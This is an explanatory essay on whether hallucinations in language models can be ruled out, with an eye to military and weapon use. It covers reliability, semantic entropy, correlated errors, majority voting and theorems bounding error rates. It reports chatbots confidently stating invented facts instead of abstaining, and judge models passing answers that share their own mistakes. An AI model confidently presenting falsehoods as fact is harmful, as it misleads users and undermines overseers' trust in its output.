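# Reliability and hallucination in AI systems: whether errors can be ruled out, and what this means for weapons

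## What a hallucination is and what a guarantee would have to say

A hallucination is a plausible but false output that a generative model presents as fact. A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images or other content by sampling from a learned probability distribution, and a language model is a generative model that produces text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. A reader who did not already know that could not have told from the form of the answers that they were false.

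The example dates from May 2025, but newer chatbots fail in the same way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, that is, declined to answer or said that it did not know.

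An invented acronym does little damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes more harmful hallucinations, such as non-existent precedents in legal briefs and false promises of a reduced fare to bereaved airline passengers. Armed forces and arms companies have taken an interest in the same models. Whether anyone can rule out such errors, or at least keep them below a known rate, depends first on how the models produce text.

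### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be fragments of words. DEEPSEEK can reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K.)

Developers first collect a corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. In the stage they call pre-training, a program works through the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. It depends only on the corpus and the model's own probabilities. The model receives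 only examples of fluent language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the birthday paper, points out that no label marks a sentence as true or false.

The system writes by drawing one word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. The corpus may not contain Adam Kalai's date of birth, but it contains many sentences like "Adam Kalai was born on" that continue with a date, so the model gives dates a high probability. If it gave all 365 days of the year the same probability, three draws would all be wrong more than 99% of the time, though each would be a well-formed date. Developers can also switch off the random draw and always take the most probable word, which makes the answer repeatable but doesn't ensure that it is true.

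Post-training then refines the model with feedback. People compare outputs, and the training program rewards the ones they prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, a program can instead check the answers and reward correct ones. This tests correctness, but only during training and only where a program can do the checking. The model still generates text by the same procedure, even when it "reasons" before answering, though the extra steps often help. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that DEEPSEEK contains 2 or 3 Ds, while the related model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

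In use, then, a model with fixed weights assigns a probability to each possible next word, and one word is chosen. No step checks the finished sentence against the world. Developers often add such checks around the model. A web search, for instance, puts relevant documents into the input, and this reduces hallucinations. But the model continues the longer text in the same way as before, and as Kalai and colleagues note, a search may find nothing useful and does not help with a miscount. They also proved a theorem about which errors to expect from a model fitted to text in this way, even when the text contains no mistakes.

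### Which errors count

Researchers disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. In language processing research, it first meant output that departed from its source, such as a summary containing something absent from the original article. Later authors extended it to false statements about the world, ignored instructions and faulty logic. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, drawn from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 wanted to distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so.

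This looseness causes practical problems. Researchers may count "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15 June" as a hallucination in one paper but not in another, so the two papers' hallucination rates can't be compared. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones. Users need warnings more for the confident false answers, because the uncertain ones already express doubt.

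The definition at the start follows the stricter usage, under which "15 June" is a hallucination when stated without hedging and only an error when hedged. The falsehood may be about the world, like the birthday, or about something in the prompt, like the letters of DEEPSEEK.

### Reliability and specification

Hallucination is one of several ways AI systems fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists basic reasoning errors, misuse of software tools and failure on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers combine all of these into a single quantity, reliability, which is the probability that a system does what is required over a stated period or number of uses, in stated conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar international definition, which defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

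The number means little without those parts. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, its reliability is 99.9% for one answer. Over 500 answers, the chance of no error is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, if errors are independent. Either figure may fail to hold for questions harder than those in the test.

"As required" can mean giving the right answer or avoiding a false one, and the choice can change which model counts as more reliable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini gave 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more reliable at giving the right answer, by 24% to 22%, but the newer model is more reliable at avoiding falsehoods, by 74% to 25%, counting abstentions.

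A specification settles such matters in advance by stating exactly what a system must do or must never do, so that someone can check the system against it. Official requirements are often less exact. *The UK's AI Principles*, a page on the British Ministry of Defence's rules for military AI, quotes the demand that systems "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters". Nobody can test a system against that demand until someone sets the parameters.

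Some specifications are easy to write. "The drone stays inside this region" is a statement about coordinates, of a kind control engineers routinely use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such specifications with the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. "Every statement is true" raises a similar difficulty. It relates the output to the world, so a proof would need a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, which the paper calls a world model. For a system that answers questions about anything, that part is very large.

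### The forms a guarantee can take

A guarantee is a claim that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions, either always or with at least a stated probability. People base such claims on quite different grounds.

One ground is mathematical proof. Formal verification proves that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. It assumes that the specification captures what people meant, that the mathematical description matches the real system and its surroundings, and that the inputs met in use belong to the set. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the result as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate how much errors in the mathematical description,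 or world model, weaken a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The Singapore document describes proofs about AI-written code, and about the software that surrounds or contains a model, as a workable line of research. According to the document, the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models themselves.

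Testing supports a statistical bound, which is a claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They write that one may conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed at random, on average once per million miles, would still complete a million miles without failure about 37% of the time, so the test supports that bound with only 63% confidence. A longer test would raise the confidence but would still rely on the assumption that test conditions resemble those in use. That assumption could fail if, for example, human drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

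Another kind of guarantee makes no claim about the model. Each output is checked before anyone uses it, and the guarantee is that nothing that fails the check gets through, however often the model errs and however little anyone understands how it works. A program that looks up every case cited in a legal brief would have stopped the invented precedents. It would have passed a real case that does not support the argument, because it only tests whether the case exists. This kind of guarantee assumes that the check tests the property that matters, that the check works, and that there is time to run it.

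Finally, designers can limit what the system is able to do, whatever it outputs. Suppose a customer-service chatbot can issue refunds, but the payment software rejects any refund above $100. A hallucination then cannot cost the company more than $100 in a single refund, although the customer may still read a false account of the refund policy. Such a limit guarantees that certain actions will not happen, provided that the system cannot get around the barrier and that the designers thought of every action worth blocking.

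### No errors, rare errors and caught errors

These guarantees support different conclusions, which people often confuse when they argue about AI reliability. "No error is possible" is a claim about every input. "Errors are rarer than a stated rate" is a claim about how often errors happen, and it assumes that some will. "Something catches the errors before they do harm" is a claim about the model together with the checks on its output.

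In most of engineering, the claim about rates is enough. Bridges became safer without anyone having to prove that a bridge cannot fall. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Some apparent contradictions shrink once the claims are separated. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain. To show that a system without hallucinations can exist, Kalai and colleagues describe a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which responds to anything else with "I don't know". Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, maintains that nobody can eradicate hallucinations and asks for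 methods of predicting when they will occur. But Cummings is discussing open-ended models, not a database with a fixed list of answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques lower the rate of hallucination, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. These positions are consistent, provided that OpenAI's claim is about what is possible in principle and not about any chatbot now on sale.

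Refuting one claim may therefore not refute the others. A model that is certain to err eventually may still err only once in ten million uses. A model that errs often may be part of a system that does little harm. If 5% of its outputs are false and a check misses a tenth of those, one output in 200 is false and goes undetected. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the outputs trigger.

### Where generative models may sit in military use

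In military use, a model's output can have very different effects. The mildest case is analysis, in which a model summarises reports, translates documents or answers a staff officer's questions. A false sentence there produces a false belief, which other evidence may correct before anybody acts on it. In target recommendation, the output is a proposal to attack a particular object or person, and a human approves or rejects it. In weapon control, the output steers, aims or fires the weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

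A language model cannot control a weapon on its own, because it only returns content in response to an input. Cummings explains that it would have to be part of an "agentic" system, in which other software turns outputs into actions without waiting for human guidance. The United States has declared that, for now, humans will supervise the targeting and release of autonomous weapons.

Public announcements do not always make clear which of these uses a company intends. In December 2024 the defence company Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", which could mean analysis, recommendation or control. Soon afterwards OpenAI cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a gun that responded to voice commands, a clear case of control.

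## Random failures, systematic failures and confabulations

Any part of a weapon can fail, with or without AI. Relays stick and sensors burn out. Engineers allow for this by estimating how often parts fail and adding spares. Whether they can handle a language model's errors in the same way depends on what kind of failure a hallucination is.

### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

The usual reference for classifying failures is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. It divides failures into random and systematic ones. Random failures occur at unpredictable times but at a stable, measurable rate. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but running ten thousand relays for a year gives a failure rate that should hold for the next ten thousand of the same type. The ILO Encyclopaedia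 gives wear and tear as a typical cause of random failures.

A systematic failure results from a flaw in design, data or use, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the commission's online dictionary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing, operating procedures or documentation can remove. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, quotes a version in which a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when the right conditions are met.

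Software doesn't wear out. If a program gives a wrong result for some input, somebody specified, wrote or configured it wrongly, and the same input in the same circumstances will produce the same wrong result again. Replacing a worn relay with a new one of the same design fixes the problem, but replacing a faulty program with a fresh copy doesn't, because the copy contains the same bug. The standard therefore counts every software failure as systematic. A language model's weights are software in this sense, since they are numbers in a file that do not change in use.

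Engineers can quantify random failures much more easily than systematic ones. According to a note in the standard, reproduced on a system-safety mailing list in *Systematic and random error in systems*, the rate of systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified because the events that lead to them cannot easily be predicted. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to the same list, adds that the standard deliberately omits such probabilities and instead uses a non-numerical grade for a component's suitability for a given safety function. Ladkin also calls the subject controversial.

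Suppose a program fails on 29 February and on no other day. Someone who tested it on randomly chosen days would measure a failure rate of about one in 1,461. That rate is real, but it depends on the mix of inputs as well as the program, so it changes when the mix changes, even if nobody has touched the program. A model's hallucination rate depends on its inputs in the same way.

### Why a spare does not help against a shared flaw

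A system can have two channels, each a complete chain from sensor to output, and fail only if both channels fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a power surge or a bug in software that both use. That cause arises once in 10,000 uses (0.1 × 1/1,000). The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million uses, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as in the first calculation. Adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would barely change this rate.

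These are common-cause failures, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw or are exposed to the same condition. Safety engineers have long treated them as a separate problem. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) covered them alongside random and systematic faults when describing a draft of the standard. Part 6 of the current edition (IEC, 2010) gives a method for quantifying them in hardware. Two copies of one program share close to 100% of their software failures, because both fail on the same inputs.

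Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the general formula to two language models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both error rates at one in 1,000 and ρ at 0.1, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 10,000, which agrees with the example above. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual rates. For models that err 10% and 5% of the time, the joint rate is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if the worse model also errs whenever the better one does.

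### Confabulations and how to detect them

Some hallucinations do not recur the way a software bug does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday were also confabulations. A consistent error, by contrast, is a false output that the model gives every time, which can happen when it has learned a common misconception from its training data.

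Since confabulations vary, a program can look for the variation. The method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether each answer implies the other, and if so the two belong together. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group.
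3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. The measure is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. A simpler version takes *p* to be the group's share of the answers.

In the simpler version, ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30. A system can decline to answer, or warn the user, when the entropy is high.

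Earlier methods computed entropy over exact wordings, so they counted changes in phrasing as uncertainty. Grouping answers by meaning mostly avoids this, but the grouping can be inaccurate. In one case, repeated samples of the model's output gave the launch date of a television service as "in 1998" or "on 1 October 1998". The program put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

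Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for prompting the model to assess whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a trained classifier.

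Those models are now several generations old, and newer detectors often do better than semantic entropy. Many use probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods on answers that varied between samples, and a probe trained on the same set of questions beat semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons. But a probe needs labelled examples and tends to lose accuracy on questions unlike them. Semantic entropy is still useful where no labelled examples exist, because it doesn't need them.

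### Errors that repeated sampling cannot find

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, so ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical true ones. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

To measure how much it matters, Tan and colleagues drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer and counted the error as consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the consistent ones. Correct answers sometimes vary a little from sample to sample, while consistent errors by definition do not, so the method can rate the false answers as safer and score below 0.5.

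The same researchers compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models. Consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Falsehoods in the corpus are not the only reason a model gives false answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model reliably answered correctly and asked them again after a harmless preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some of the answers became false. They also set the threshold of certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the false answers were above it. These confident errors were not just noise. For a Llama model answering trivia questions, the overlap between the confident errors under two different preambles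 was 27%, against less than 4% expected by chance. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put the share of confident errors at 9% to 43%.

Those experiments used fairly small models, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. Students on a computer science course asked it graduate-level science questions, repeating each one 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. A smaller version of the model was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. When the students told the smaller version to reason step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%, so a system that accepted all such answers would still often be wrong on these questions.

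### Random in content, systematic in cause

The invented birthdays look like random failures because a different seed gives a different date. If they were random failures in the engineering sense, engineers could measure their rate once and allow for it.

But whether a relay fails on a given day is random, whereas DeepSeek-V3 got the birthday wrong in all three attempts, and chance affected only which wrong date it gave. It was wrong each time because it had no reliable record of the date and its training led it to give one anyway. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which develops a later method of the same family, similarly explains that models answer questions beyond their knowledge because training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention. Replacing the model with an identical copy would not correct the error,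 but changing its design might, for example by adding more data, access to a search engine or a rule for abstaining.

A confabulation is therefore random in content but systematic in cause. The sotorasib question fits this description less well, because the model sometimes answered it correctly, so chance also decided whether it failed. One could ask the question a thousand times and measure a stable error rate, but that rate would apply only to that question, and the next would have a different rate. An average over many questions depends on which questions people ask, just as the failure rate of the 29 February program depends on the date.

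### The same answer every time

If random draws make a model's output unpredictable, developers might switch them off. Cummings treats non-determinism as a central danger of generative AI and describes neural networks as non-deterministic, meaning that they never give the same output twice for the same input. The paper also plots AI systems by non-determinism and potential harm, with generative AI in weapons at the high end of both scales.

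This is wrong as a description of neural networks. With fixed weights, the same input gives the same probabilities, and only the random draw from them varies. Farquhar and colleagues obtained their varied answers by changing only the random seed. Tan and colleagues evaluated each model's "greedy" answer, produced by always choosing the most probable word, partly because other researchers can reproduce it. An ordinary image classifier makes no random draw when in use.

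Small differences can remain in practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which may vary on a busy server. When two words are almost equally probable, a difference in rounding can change which one the model outputs. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order, which usually makes the system somewhat slower.

Determinism does not make a model's answers correct. Every error that Tan and colleagues studied was in a greedy answer. If a developer switches off the random draw for the birthday question, the model may give the same wrong answer, 15 June, every time, and there is then no variation to reveal the confabulation. Cummings's own example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence doesn't require randomness either, since a deterministic classifier would make the same mistake each time it received the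 same image.

Determinism is still useful because testers can reproduce a failure and investigators can replay an accident. But it applies only to identical inputs, and a camera on a moving drone hardly ever records the same image twice. A repeatable model can still respond very differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, as the false answers after a harmless preamble showed. The paper's underlying concern is therefore still valid despite its mistake about determinism. Cummings mainly demands a way to predict when hallucinations will occur, and switching off the random draw does not provide one.

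### Errors that different models share

Two copies of one model share the same flaws, so designers might instead pair models from different companies. This helps less the more the models' errors overlap. Bradley (2024) reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on a much larger scale. In one collection of multiple-choice answers from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate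 models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This affects the common practice of using one model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked their answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. This seems to conflict with the 60% figure, but the two studies counted different things. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% covers all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model may have answered correctly, and the answers were free text. A second model can therefore be right in many cases where the first is wrong, yet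 tend to repeat the first model's mistake when it is also wrong.

Tan and colleagues used the first of these facts. They gave one model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the scores on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, for probes trained and tested on the same set of questions. This method is the most direct improvement on semantic entropy for the errors that semantic entropy misses, although it still fails to detect some of them.

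Choosing a second model from a different family may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 openly available models to judge claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is limited because, with error rates this high, about half of the joint errors come from the first term of the formula, *p*₁*p*₂, which depends only on the two models' accuracy.

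A safety-critical system would need much lower error rates, and the balance would then reverse, with most joint errors coming from correlation rather than chance. At one error in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the correlation term accounts for about 99% of joint errors. Diversity would matter most at these low error rates, but it would also be hardest to measure, because joint failures would occur about once in 10,000 tests and observing even a few would take tens of thousands.

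### Bias and variance

Statisticians usually separate errors that average out from errors that don't. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. One thermometer reads 23 three times in a row, and another reads 17, 20 and 23. The first has a bias of 3 degrees and no variance, so averaging its readings still gives 23. The second has variance but no bias, and its readings average exactly 20. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

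Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They usually took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and calculated what share of the error was variance. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety.

Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To test that, the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up more of the error in the longer half. The researchers expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the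 steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This need not conflict with the finding that consistent errors persist as models grow, because the tasks differ. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Variance tended to make up a larger share of the error as models grew only on the hardest questions, and that trend was noisy. A summary of one document may therefore fail mostly through consistent errors, and a plan with fifty steps mostly through random ones.

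### What voting and redundancy can remove

Averaging a model's answers reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

Majority voting has a similar limit, and it can make results worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 11 independent samples is right about 75% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Voting has no effect on an error the model makes consistently. When the answers scatter, as they do for Kalai's birthday, voting cannot produce the missing date, but the system can abstain when no answer has a majority.

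Voting among different models can remove errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they all make. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on a fraction β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β, so anyone who relies on a group of models has to count the joint failures directly.

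A system can sample a decision ten times before acting on it, but it also cannot average over repeated attempts at the action itself, because the first attempt changes the situation. This removes much of the benefit of averaging for long sequences of actions, where variance is largest.

Redundancy still protects against failures of the computers, sensors and power supplies that a model runs on. But according to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, a component counts as an independent layer of protection only if its designers demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failures with the other layers. On the evidence so far, language models from different companies do not meet that condition. A check that works on a different principle, such as a program that compares a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites, is more likely to meet it if it doesn't take the coordinates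 from the model.

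## Why a model that must always answer will sometimes be wrong

Averaging and voting cannot supply a fact that none of the models has learned. Since 2023 researchers have proved several theorems about what happens when a model answers anyway. The theorems rest on different assumptions, and only some give a rate of error, but people often merge them into the single claim that hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) even write, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

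### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that follow no pattern. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out from other sentences whether it is true, whereas a model can learn the rule for judging a statement such as 572 < 120,523.

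Their setting deliberately favors the model. The training data consist of *n* documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one such fact, and every fact is true. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact that appears nowhere in the training data. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing devised a method that estimates it as the fraction of documents whose fact appears exactly once. The reasoning is that if one document is removed from the data at random, its fact is new to the remaining documents only if it appeared once.

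The theorem is most informative for models that are close to calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities agree with actual frequencies. For a model that generates text, it means that the statements it generates with a given probability also appear in the source with that probability, on average. Kalai and Vempala proved that for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

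Here *M* is the fraction of documents whose fact appears only once, and miscalibration is the distance from perfect calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. *F* is the number of facts of the kind in question, and *H* is the number of plausible falsehoods of that kind. Suppose that half of all reports about lunches appear only once, that there are a million plausible false reports for each true one, and that a perfectly calibrated model learned from a million documents. The bound is then 50% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 49%.

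The proof relies on the fact that a calibrated model cannot, on the whole, give the facts it has seen more probability than the source gives them. The statements it has not seen therefore together receive a probability roughly equal to the missing mass. The data do not distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. The argument needs a regularity assumption, which in its simplest form is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

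The bound is high only for facts that tend to appear once in the training data. The title of a published article usually appears many times, in indexes and on its authors' web pages, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Those errors must have another cause, such as a model being too small to store every title. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce hallucinations by making the model less calibrated.

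### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to errors of other kinds. They did this by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. In their test, half of the statements are valid ones from the training source. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from all *E* plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would generate it with probability above 1/*E* and rejects it otherwise. If there are *V* valid statements, then

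error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model's own outputs pass the threshold and how often the training text does. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of the errors. That makes *aE* statements, each of which the model generates with probability above 1/*E*, so it generates one of them with probability at least *a*.
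2. Suppose the classifier wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction *r* of the training text. The model's own outputs then fail the threshold with probability at least *r* − δ. Valid statements account for at most *V*/*E* of this, since there are at most *V* of them and each has probability at most 1/*E*. The rest are errors.
3. The errors in the first step passed the threshold and those in the second failed it, so the two can be added. The total is at least *a* + *r* − *V*/*E* − δ. On the half-and-half test the misclassification rate is (*a* + *r*)/2, which explains the factor of 2.

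Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday is not in the data. For those people, the classifier cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it misclassifies about half of the statements. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 100% on these questions, and so about 20% across all birthday questions.

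The exact bound for this case subtracts 2/364, about half a percentage point, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the second correction is about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a model with δ = 0 is only 8%. With a billion, the correction is half a point and the minimum is 19%. Kalai and colleagues constructed a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20%, so nobody can raise the bound much further.

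The general inequality covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically, because both end in "out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and both prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much training data it has.

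This argument depends on δ being small. Pre-training makes it small, because if the model's outputs passed the threshold too often or too rarely, rescaling its probabilities would reduce the training penalty. Post-training has other objectives, and OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pre-training alone.

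### Statements outside the training data

If calibration forces errors, developers might hope to avoid them by giving it up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Let *K* be the largest number of statements that could be true and *U* the number of unseen statements. Then, with probability at least 1 − η,

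hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(η*U*)).

If at most one unseen statement in a million can be true and η is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. Then, with 99% probability, a model that writes new statements 10% of the time hallucinates at least 9.999% of the time. The bound holds whether the model spreads its probability over many new statements or concentrates it on a few, because each is almost certainly false.

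The number of training documents does not appear in this bound. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound included a correction that grew with the corpus, so enough data might still have eliminated hallucination. They could remove the correction only by adding another assumption. More data may still lead a model to produce fewer new statements, but in this framework it does not make the new ones true.

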